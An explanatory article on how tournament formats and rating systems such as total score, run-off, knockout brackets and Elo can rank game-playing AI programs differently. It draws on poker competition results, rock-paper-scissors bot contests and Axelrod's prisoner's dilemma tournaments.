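# How Competition and Leaderboard Formats Reward Brittle, Narrow Strategies in AI Systems

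## How a contest turns matches into a ranking

Researchers and companies often rank AI systems by contest. Programs play poker, StarCraft or football against one another, prediction models compete on the same hidden data, people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and software agents attempt the same list of tasks. There are many ways to combine the results into a ranking, so two organisers can run the same entrants through the same games and name different winners. Some rules favour an entrant that does well against nearly everybody, while others favour one that has found a way to beat the particular opponents in that contest and might do poorly against different ones.

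### The payoff table and four formats

A payoff table lists each entrant's average result against every other entrant. Here is an invented one for four game-playing programs. Each number is the percentage of games that the row program wins against the column program.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 60 | 56.7 |
| B | 45 | – | 60 | 95 | 66.7 |
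| C | 45 | 40 | – | 70 | 51.7 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 30 | – | 25.0 |

An organiser fills in such a table by holding a round robin, in which every entrant plays every other the same number of times. This is thorough but takes many matches, since n entrants make n(n − 1)/2 pairings. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for AI coding agents, had 45 pairings for its ten original entrants, and an entrant that joined late played only five opponents.

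The simplest way to pick a winner is the total-score rule, which ranks entrants by the sum or average of their results over all opponents. Under this rule, B wins by ten points. Most of that lead comes from games against D, the weakest program, of which B wins 95% and A only 60%. But A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other entrant head to head, including B. The term comes from voting theory, which Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, apply to AI by treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the systems. As they point out, voting rules that add up points can fail to pick a Condorcet winner.

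The run-off rule removes the lowest scorer, recomputes the scores among those left, and repeats. It removes D first. Without D, the averages are 55% for A, 52.5% for B and 42.5% for C, so C is removed next, and A then beats B. A Condorcet winner such as A always wins under this rule, because it scores above 50% against any set of remaining opponents, while the average over all remaining entrants is exactly 50%, so it can never be last.

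Rules that always pick a Condorcet winner can reward two entrants for colluding, with one throwing its match to help the other win. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider and Schvartzman, 2016) proves that under every such rule, there is some set of results in which a pair can raise its joint chance of winning by a third this way. AI contests often let one team enter several programs, so this could happen in practice.

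A knockout bracket drops the loser of each match until one entrant remains. It needs only n − 1 matches for n entrants, but the draw affects who wins. If a single game decides each match among the four programs, and the draw pairs A with C and B with D, B wins the tournament 49% of the time and A 30%. If it pairs A with B and C with D instead, B's chance falls to 32%, about the same as A's 31%. Longer matches help A. If the better program always won, A would win from any position in the bracket, as a Condorcet winner must. Entrants that lose to somebody depend more on luck, or on whoever makes the draw. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) cites a theorem that Vassilevska Williams proved in 2010: an entrant that beats at least half of the field can win under some bracket, provided that everyone who beats it loses to somebody it beats.

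*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the trade-off between the number of comparisons and accuracy. Its training method generates eight answers to the same request, ranks them in a small tournament judged by a language model, and trains the system towards the higher-ranked answers. On travel planning, systems trained with full round robins (28 comparisons per group) beat a set of reference answers 32.9% of the time. A knockout seeded by a preliminary round gave 32.5% with 14 comparisons. Double elimination, in which an entrant leaves after two defeats, gave 30.2% with a random draw and also used 14 comparisons. This evidence is indirect because the figures measure the trained systems, not the rankings, but it fits the arithmetic above in suggesting that a short format can work well if the draw is good.

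A ladder has no fixed schedule. Entrants join when they like, and the organiser pairs each one with opponents near its current rank. *DR-Arena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that search the web and write up what they find, uses a related scheme with a fixed length. It starts from a random order and then runs four rounds between agents of similar rating. Pairing by rank greatly reduces the number of matches, but it also changes which results matter. B would seldom meet D on a ladder, so the lopsided wins that put B first in the round robin would carry less weight.

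### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

When entrants have faced different opponents, a plain average is unfair to those with the harder schedule. Organisers then usually fit ratings. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo designed for chess players. It gives each entrant one number and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are the ratings of A and B. Equal ratings mean even chances, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each game the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser gives up the same amount. Here p is the chance of winning that the formula gave the winner beforehand, and K is a constant, typically 16 or 32. An upset therefore moves the ratings a lot and an expected win hardly at all.

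The Bradley–Terry method, based on a 1952 statistical model, uses the same formula but fits all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the full set of results most likely. The order of the games therefore does not matter, which is why *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares AI answers to questions about the scientific literature, uses this method instead of game-by-game updating. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the common choice for language-model leaderboards.

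The formula makes the strong assumption that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. If A beats B three games in four (3 to 1), and B beats C three games in four, then A has to beat C nine games in ten (9 to 1). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that ratings can reproduce a payoff table exactly only if this holds for every trio of entrants. As *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) points out, real games often violate this assumption, even when the entrants have a clear order from strongest to weakest.

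Balduzzi and colleagues showed that when the assumption fails, the fitted ratings still reproduce each entrant's total score but may not match the results of individual pairings. In a complete round robin, ranking by rating is therefore the same as ranking by total score. For the four invented programs, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B nearly 60 points above A and predicts that B wins 58% of their games, but in the table A wins 55% of them.

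### Cycles and clones

The assumption fails most clearly when entrants form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A field that consists of a cycle has no Condorcet winner, and a single number per entrant cannot describe who beats whom. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins.

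Cycles also occur among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for Go programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one that relied on a network that estimates who is winning and one that relied on a network that proposes moves. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of games, the move-proposing version beat a program named Zen in every game, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

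The choice of opponents can change which of two players ranks higher. *CHSM8* (2026) presents several chess models, one of which, PLAYER-BASE, scored 56% over 1,000 games against Otter, another group's model. Against the chess engine Stockfish, limited to a strength of 2000, Otter scored slightly above 50% and PLAYER-BASE only about 35%. Ratings based on games against Stockfish alone put Otter ahead, 2021 to 1890. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 64,746 games among the study's 20 players puts PLAYER-BASE ahead, 2006 to 1972.

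Even an entrant that brings nothing new can change a ranking. Let rock, paper and scissors play a round robin. Each wins one match and loses one, so each scores 50%. Now a second scissors player enters. It is a clone, an entrant that behaves the same, or nearly the same, as another entrant. Count a draw as half a win:

| | Beats | Draws with | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | both scissors | – | paper | 67% |
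| Each scissors | paper | the other scissors | rock | 50% |
| Paper | rock | – | both scissors | 33% |

Rock leads because someone added a second copy of scissors, which rock beats. No player changed how it plays. Elo ratings have the same problem. Fitted to these four players, they put rock about 180 points above paper and give it a 74% chance of beating paper, even though it always loses that match.

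Clones can distort Elo ratings even when the results contain no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten identical Bs in the pool, the Elo ratings imply only a 63% chance that A beats C, because the many close games against the copies outweigh the one lopsided pairing. Near-duplicates are common in AI contests, where a developer may enter several versions of one system. One proposed remedy, Nash averaging, weights opponents so that extra copies of one make no difference.

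### Average case and worst case

Total scores and ratings both measure how a system does on average against an opponent pool, the set of entrants or fixed programs it is scored against. Exploitability measures the worst case, which is how much the system loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses every game to an opponent who always throws paper. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can do better than break even against it on average.

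The two measures can differ widely. *DeepStack* (2017), the report on an expert-level poker program, points out that the random player ties with one who nearly always throws rock, so their match doesn't show how differently they would fare against a good opponent. The same thing happened with poker programs. Slumbot and Act1, which took second and third place between them in a computer poker competition, nearly tied when they played each other. The DeepStack team then used a simple search program to look for profitable replies to each. It won 1.3 big blinds a hand less from Act1 than from Slumbot, the big blind being the larger of the two forced opening bets. All three competition programs that the team tested lost more to the search program than the 0.75 big blinds a hand that a player would lose by always folding.

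A system that aims for the best average has to take risks with its worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who always throws rock, the random player scores 50% and a player who always throws paper scores 100%. If the opponent switches to scissors, the paper player scores nothing. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies how poker programs can adapt to their opponents, describes the same tradeoff, in which the strategy that earns the most against one opponent can become highly exploitable if the guess about that opponent is wrong.

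A contest might reasonably reward either average or worst-case performance. The average is the better guide if the pool resembles the opponents or tasks that the system will meet in use, and nobody there is looking for its weaknesses. Taking full advantage of weak play is then a real skill, and on that view B deserves its win over A. The worst case matters more where an opponent has time and motive to study the system, as in computer security or poker for money.

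Worst-case measures can give the same score to programs of very different quality. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a program can be, though the first is clearly better. The paper therefore also proposes measuring how much training an opponent needs to win. Researchers cannot compute exploitability exactly in large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points. They search for weaknesses instead, and may miss some.

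A narrow strategy is a way of playing or answering that works against only a small range of opponents or tasks. A brittle system loses most of its performance when opponents, tasks or conditions change modestly. A rock-paper-scissors player who throws only paper against opponents who throw rock is both narrow and brittle. A program that plays one form of poker almost perfectly is narrow because it cannot play chess, but it is sound because no poker opponent can win much from it. Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019) note in *Ludii as a Competition Platform* that specialising in one game often brings a substantial advantage in it. Even a system that beats a large and varied field can have a weakness that no entrant happened to look for. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

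### What organisers decide

The organiser largely determines which of these qualities a contest rewards by choosing who is in the pool, who plays whom and how often, how to add up the results, and what entrants learn before the final scoring.

How often pairs meet matters because one game is weak evidence. In *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2022) criticise schedules in which each pair meets once as very noisy, and instead give extra matches to leading entrants whose results are still uncertain. The ranking also depends on how results are scored, including how much a draw is worth. Stephenson and colleagues plan round robins with three points for a win and one for a draw, which puts cautious players at a disadvantage.

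Their plans also cover what entrants might know in advance. Teams may know which games their programs will play, know only that the games come from a public library, or face new held-out games, which the organisers keep hidden until the final scoring. Programs may get no practice time, practice on the scored games themselves, or practice on variants, such as the same game with a different board. The more a team knows, the more it can gain by tuning for those conditions. In the league that Stephenson and colleagues propose, which would run for months, teams might rework a program between matches to suit its next opponent.

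## Poker programs: one set of matches, two winners

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by both the total-score rule and the run-off rule, and in several years the two rules produced different winners. The contest began in 2006 and drew entries from research groups and hobbyists. In its two-player events, each program played thousands of hands against every other, so the results form payoff tables like those in the previous section, but with winnings instead of win percentages.

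The game was Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the chips already bet, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the better hand wins the pot. In limit poker the rules fix the size of each raise, while in no-limit poker a player can raise by any amount up to all of its chips. In heads-up (two-player) games, whatever one player wins, the other loses.

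### The two rules

*The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes how the first organisers reduced the effect of luck. Two programs played 1,000 hands, then swapped seats and replayed the same cards with their memories reset, so that each played both sides of every deal. The organisers ran two separate tournaments, one for total winnings and one for the number of opponents beaten. Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, won both.

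The other three programs in the first tournament formed a cycle. BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.53 small bets a hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1.17, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19. A small bet is the fixed raise in the early rounds of limit poker. BluffBot came second on total winnings and Teddy came last, although Teddy had won their match.

Later contests used two rules that competitors called total bankroll and instant run-off. Total bankroll applies the total-score rule to chips, and instant run-off applies the run-off rule to average winnings. In 2007 AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted the contest, announced that it would judge programs on robustness (the ability to beat any opponent head to head) and on the ability to learn to take more money from weaker opponents. Instant run-off fits the first aim, and total bankroll fits the second.

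### The 2008 results

The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* gives the full table of no-limit results. Each pair of programs played 100,000 hands, and each number is the row program's winnings in small bets per hand.

| | vs Tartanian2 | vs BluffBot | vs Hyperborean | vs Ballarat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | – | −0.611 | −0.625 | 5.371 | 1.378 |
| BluffBot | 0.611 | – | −0.109 | 2.566 | 1.023 |
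| Hyperborean | 0.625 | 0.109 | – | 2.130 | 0.954 |
| Ballarat | −5.371 | −2.566 | −2.130 | – | −3.355 |

Hyperborean beat all three opponents, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but it had only the third-best average. Tartanian2, from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to both of its serious rivals but had the best average because it won more than twice as much from Ballarat as any other program did. Winning anything above about 4.3 small bets a hand from Ballarat would have been enough to put Tartanian2 first on total winnings.

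The run-off goes as follows:

| | All four | Without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 0.954 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| BluffBot | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
| Tartanian2 | 1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – | – |

Once Ballarat was eliminated, Tartanian2 dropped from first to last and was eliminated next. Hyperborean then beat BluffBot. The organisers used only the run-off for this event, so Hyperborean was the official winner, and the top three finished in the reverse of their order by total winnings.

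A second copy of Ballarat, a weak program, would have increased Tartanian2's lead over BluffBot on total winnings from 0.36 to 0.97. The run-off would have removed both copies first and ended the same way.

In the limit event of the same year, the organisers applied two ranking rules to one set of matches. Each pair of the nine programs played 60,000 hands, for a total of more than two million. One rule ranked programs by total bankroll, and the other used a run-off procedure based on matches won, regardless of margin. GS4-Beta, another Carnegie Mellon program, won on bankroll with an average of 0.201 small bets a hand, though it won only four of its eight matches. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won all eight of its matches but came third on bankroll with 0.181.

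GS4-Beta lost to each of the next four programs on the bankroll list, but by no more than 0.036 a hand. It made up for these losses against the two weakest entrants, GUS and Dr. Sahbak, winning about 0.7 a hand from each. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won 0.476 and 0.566 a hand from the same two. Without the matches against those two, GS4-Beta's average falls to 0.033 a hand, the lowest of the top five.

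Hyperborean08-Equilibrium's perfect record included a win over its sister program, Hyperborean08-Online, by 0.002 small bets a hand, with a stated uncertainty of 0.014. That match was effectively a tie, but a rule that counts wins gives it the same weight as a win by half a bet a hand.

### Later contests and a dealing error

In 2010 both heads-up games had different winners under the two scoring rules, according to the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), the Alberta team behind Hyperborean. In limit poker, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off. In no-limit, Tartanian4 won on total bankroll and Hyperborean won the run-off, where Carnegie Mellon's run-off version of Tartanian4 finished third. By then some teams were submitting a different version of their program for each rule, so the two rankings no longer covered exactly the same entrants.

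The no-limit event again had different winners under the two rules in 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, reports that Hyperborean won the run-off without losing a match. It came second on total bankroll, behind Little.Rock, which had won many chips from some of the weaker entries. Slumbot, by the hobbyist Eric Jackson, won the heads-up limit event under both rules.

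The 2016 no-limit contest also seemed at first to have two winners. Brown and Sandholm, in *Baby Tartanian8*, describe their program as first on total bankroll and third in the run-off, as the organisers had announced. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, withdrew the run-off result that August. The organisers had run extra matches to separate the top four programs, but those matches all used the same sequence of cards because Waugh had generated 64-bit starting numbers for the shuffles and the dealing program was written for 32-bit ones. The many extra hands therefore amounted to a sample of about two. After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 was first in the run-off as well, with Slumbot second and Act1 third.

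Close contests are especially vulnerable to such errors. No match among these three programs was decided by more than 24 milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. With margins that small, even a correct run-off takes a great many hands to identify the better program.

In 2017 Intermission won the no-limit event under both rules. Waugh (2017) reported in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* that PokerBot5 came second on total bankroll and fifth in the run-off. Its bankroll average of 327 milliblinds a hand was so close to Intermission's 330 that Waugh had only about 65% confidence in their order. Against the four programs that finished above it in the run-off, PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 milliblinds a hand.

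The run-off itself has a weakness, which can also be seen in the 2017 scores. Slumbot finished sixth, just below PokerBot5, with an average loss of 107 milliblinds a hand to the five programs above it. PokerBot5 was losing 209 a hand to the top four, so it could have had a better average than Slumbot when Slumbot went out only by winning more than 300 a hand from Slumbot. Slumbot therefore lost no more than about 58 a hand to the top four, far less than PokerBot5 did, and still finished below it. A run-off removes the profits from the weakest entrants early on, but a program can keep benefiting from large wins against a middling opponent for as long as that opponent stays in.

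### Why near-equilibrium programs survive a run-off

Many of the strongest entrants tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium player that takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent.

This guarantee helps an exact equilibrium player survive a run-off, for much the same reason that a Condorcet winner always survives one. The player's average is never below zero, whichever opponents remain, and the averages of all remaining programs add up to zero, so it may end up tied, but no opponent can eliminate it by beating it.

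The usual way to approach an equilibrium is an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation, which *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) describes. The computer plays the game against itself repeatedly. On each pass, it compares what its current strategy earned at every decision with what each available action would have earned. It keeps a running total of these differences, called regrets, and uses the totals to set its strategy for the next pass. The average of the strategies over all passes approaches an equilibrium.

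Solving all of limit hold'em this way would have needed about 4.5 petabytes of memory, so teams solved a simplified game. They grouped similar hands and treated each group as one hand. In no-limit poker they also allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program matched the real situation to the nearest one in the simplified game and played the strategy stored there. The resulting strategy is an equilibrium of the simplified game but only approximates one in the real game, so it does not carry the full guarantee.

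Even an exact equilibrium strategy gives up some winnings when programs are ranked by total bankroll, because it protects against the best possible opponent and does not change when the actual opponent makes the same mistake a thousand times. Programs of this kind tend to win only slightly against weak opponents, as Milec, Kubíček and Lisý note in work on how to exploit such opponents safely. But a big win over a weak program does not prove a deliberate attempt to exploit it, since two cautious programs can profit by very different amounts from the same blunders. The 2008 table shows only how much Tartanian2 won from Ballarat.

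### Exploiting weak players as a skill

A program that finds and exploits its opponents' mistakes has an ability that the equilibrium player lacks. That ability is narrow if it works only against opponents the program's designers have seen.

Bard and colleagues, of the Alberta group, tested this with logs from the 2010 contest. They had at least 8.4 million hands for each of 13 programs, and first computed counter-strategies to these programs offline. A best response, the most profitable reply to a known opponent, can lose badly to a different one, so the team computed more careful replies that gave up some profit to limit losses. They kept a set of four that worked well against the field as a whole. During a match, their program estimated from the hands played so far how much each of the four would earn, and gave more weight to the better ones.

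The team then played the program against the entrants of the 2011 limit contest, leaving out one that failed to run. The program averaged 317 milliblinds a hand, against 277 for Calamari, which had won on total bankroll. Alberta's own 2011 entry had come third with 224. In a separate test against imitations of the 2010 programs, the adaptive program averaged 293 and a fixed near-equilibrium strategy averaged 174.

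This is fairly good evidence of a real skill, because none of the four replies had been computed against a 2011 entrant. But it comes from one contest a year later, and several program names appear in both years. There is less to exploit when fewer programs are weak. In the 2012 limit event, Alberta's bankroll entry generated new strategies during play and came fourth. The team member who wrote for IEEE Spectrum thought their ordinary near-equilibrium strategy would have done better in many of its matches, probably because many opponents were close to equilibrium themselves. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still described the success of such methods in games with hidden information as quite limited.

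### How exploitable the winners were

Both rules score programs only against the opponents that enter. Researchers had to build the worst-case opponent themselves. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, were the first to do this exactly for serious limit hold'em programs. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, and a computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years for one pass. The team avoided most of this work by organising the calculation around the public bets and shared cards, and by handling all the possible private hands together. They also merged deals that differ only in the names of the suits. A full calculation then took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

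They measured several entrants from 2010. The table sets their exploitability beside the places they took in the contest.

| Program | Place in 2010 limit event | Exploitability (milliblinds a hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | third in run-off | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | second on bankroll | 141 |
| GGValuta | second in run-off | 237 |
| Rockhopper | first in run-off | 300 |
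| PULPO | first on bankroll | 399 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds a hand, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Among the top three programs in the run-off, the more exploitable ones finished higher. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean's run-off version but beat it by about 3 milliblinds a hand.

PULPO's case is easier to explain because its author was not aiming for an equilibrium. The program always took the same action in the same situation, which made it more exploitable but earned it more from weak opponents. At a 2012 symposium, Johanson similarly reported that the program closest to equilibrium did not always win earlier limit run-offs. An opponent needs to know a program's weaknesses to win the full amount in the table, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could do so without having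 the complete strategy in advance.

No-limit poker was too large for this exact method. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead designed local best response, the simple search program that the DeepStack team also used in the tests described in the previous section. It needs access to the strategy of the program being tested, its opponent. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private hands the opponent might hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would have taken that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A hand that the opponent would usually have folded therefore becomes unlikely once the opponent raises.

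To choose its own action, local best response looks only one step ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold at once and that otherwise nobody will bet again. The expected value of raising by a chips is then

U(a) = f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds, P is the pot, c is the number of chips needed to call, and w is the chance of having the better hand at the end against the hands that would not fold. The program makes a similar calculation for calling and picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value. Because it plays by the ordinary rules, its average winnings can't exceed those of the best possible opponent. They are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

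Lisý and Bowling ran it against four strong competition programs. These are its winnings in milliblinds a hand:

| Program | Folding and calling only | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

In the last two columns, local best response only checked or called during the first two betting rounds. It did much worse when it could bet from the start, because it tended to bet too much too early. With this restriction, all four programs lost more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand, and more than a hundred times the margins between the top three programs in the 2016 contest.

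These conditions favor the attacker, since no entrant could look up its opponent's strategy for every possible hand. A rival might not have been able to win three big blinds a hand in the actual contest, but the figures do show that the leading programs were far from equilibrium, which neither scoring rule had revealed. One probable reason is that the top three programs of 2016 were all built the same way, from simplified versions of the game, and none was designed to look for the errors this simplification causes.

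Most of those errors seem to have come from grouping hands together. Local best response still won more than 4,700 milliblinds a hand from each of the Hyperborean programs when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to bet sizes from the programs' own simplified game. They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but allowed for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 milliblinds a hand to this program when limited to those sizes, and won 2,403 when it could use others. The loss also illustrates a limit of the test, because a full calculation within the same restricted game found that the program could be beaten for 90 milliblinds a hand.

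The four did not include Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 contest, because its team could not support the test in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, partly because of the competition's 200-gigabyte storage limit. Its full strategy took up 16 terabytes. To make it fit, Brown and Sandholm had the program always choose the same action in a given situation after the first betting round, where the full strategy sometimes chose at random.

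## Rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma contests: how the entrants decide the winner

In the poker contests, one weak program could determine which entrant came first on total winnings. The influence of the other entrants is easier to see in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, because the games are simple and researchers have rerun old tournaments with entrants added or removed.

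### Dummy opponents in rock-paper-scissors

Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised an international contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. No opponent can beat random play on average, so if every entrant had played at random, luck alone would have decided the result. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, an online discussion of the rules, barred the random player and added that nobody should want to enter it anyway. It was bound to finish mid-table because it could not exploit weaker programs.

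Billings told entrants that the field would include suboptimal players, to make sure there was something to exploit. The entries played one another and a standard set of "dummy bots" (Billings, 2000). One always threw rock, another cycled through the three throws in a fixed order, and a third took its throws from the digits of pi. Others reacted to the opponent, for example by throwing whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous throw.

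A match lasted 1,000 throws. Each program started without its opponent's identity or any data from earlier matches, so it had to detect the opponent's habits during the match. Billings planned two rankings, one by the total-score rule and one by the run-off rule, as in the later poker contests.

Randolph Jones, a participant in the discussion, doubted that such a contest could find the best program. Any non-random program is predictable in principle, so Jones expected the winner to be whichever program happened to suit the mix of entrants. Billings replied that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones regardless of the exact mix. David desJardins asked why, in that case, the organiser needed to add stupid programs.

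### How Iocaine Powder predicted its opponents

Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won. It began with several methods of predicting the opponent's next throw. The most important kind searched the match for earlier moments that resembled the present one. In an example from *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice*, an opponent has followed two scissors with rock on four of the last five occasions, so after two more scissors, rock is likely and paper is the right reply. Iocaine Powder ran such searches with six lengths of history. It also had a method that counted how often each throw occurred, and one that guessed at random.

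It then turned each prediction into several possible replies. Suppose a method predicts rock. The obvious reply is paper, but an opponent who expects paper will throw scissors, which makes rock the better choice. An opponent who foresees that too will throw paper, so the third candidate is scissors. One more step leads back to paper. Three further candidates came from applying the same method to Iocaine Powder's own throws, in case the opponent was using it to predict them. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* calls this "Sicilian reasoning", after a scene in the film *The Princess Bride*.

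Finally, the program tracked how well each candidate would have done so far in the match and played the most successful one. The simplest candidates soon had the best record against the always-rock dummy, while a deeper one had the best record against an opponent that second-guessed the program.

### Average winnings and worst losses

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues turned these old programs into a test for modern AI systems. Their pool has 43 programs, 18 of them dummies from the first contest. They measure each program's average result against the pool and its average loss to the member that beats it most heavily. Both are scored as throws won minus throws lost in a match of 1,000 throws.

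| Program | Average result | Worst loss within the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg, the winner of a second contest the following year, added more predictors to Iocaine Powder's method. Across the pool, the worst loss ranges from 1.2, for the random player, to 1,000, and averages 316.1. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two measures by subtracting a program's worst loss from its average result. This score ranks Phasenbott behind four programs with lower average results.

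The team trained eight learning programs against each member of the pool to look for better-suited opponents outside it. The best of the eight won 420.3 on average, about 100 more than the best opponent already in the pool.

These results mostly support Billings over Jones. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won many points while losing almost none to any opponent, so they didn't beat some programs at the expense of losing to others. Some evidence also suggests that skill at prediction carries over to new opponents. The team trained a neural network to predict the throws of 30 randomly chosen programs, then tested it on matches among the other 13. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the programs it had trained on and about 33% for guessing. But all of these programs came from the same small community at about the same time, and many were deliberately weak.

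A pool with weak members also favors programs that train against the pool over those that learn only by playing copies of themselves. PopRL, which trained against the pool, averaged 258 against it, while the self-play programs averaged no more than 18. PopRL's training strongly rewarded learning opponents' habits, whereas self-play mainly rewards being unpredictable.

The scoring rule affects how much a program gains from beating a weak opponent. RPS Contest, a later online contest, ranks programs by the proportion of matches they win and stops a match once one side is certain to win, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The top programs win 80% to 90% of their matches. Under this rule, a program gains nothing by beating a dummy by 900 throws instead of 50. Random play still finishes near the middle, winning about half of its matches.

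### Tit-for-Tat and the kingmakers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection.

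Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited researchers in 1979 to submit programs for a round robin of this repeated game. He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Each program played a 200-round match against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected earned 200 each.

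The winner was Tit-for-Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-Tat can never outscore an opponent, because it falls 5 points behind when the opponent defects first and can at best catch up later. It won because both it and its opponents scored highly in their matches. It also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs, and many writers took the two victories as evidence that Tit-for-Tat is a good strategy in general.

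Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, disputed this conclusion. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) The top eight programs in the first tournament were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect. They scored close to 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other programs. Axelrod called two of these, Downing and Graaskamp, kingmakers because they affected the order so much. Tit-for-Tat scored 597 points against each of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, which came second, scored 601 against Downing but only 310 against Graaskamp.

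The full table of scores, which Rapoport and colleagues reprint, is enough to calculate the averages without the kingmakers:

| Program | All 15 | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |

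Tit-for-Tat loses first place if either kingmaker is absent. If both are absent, it comes eighth, behind all the other nice programs. The kingmakers themselves finished ninth and tenth.

Rapoport and colleagues also tried a format that divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. They used the original scores to calculate the result of all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-Tat reached the final most often, in 42.1% of the tournaments, but won only 11.0%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

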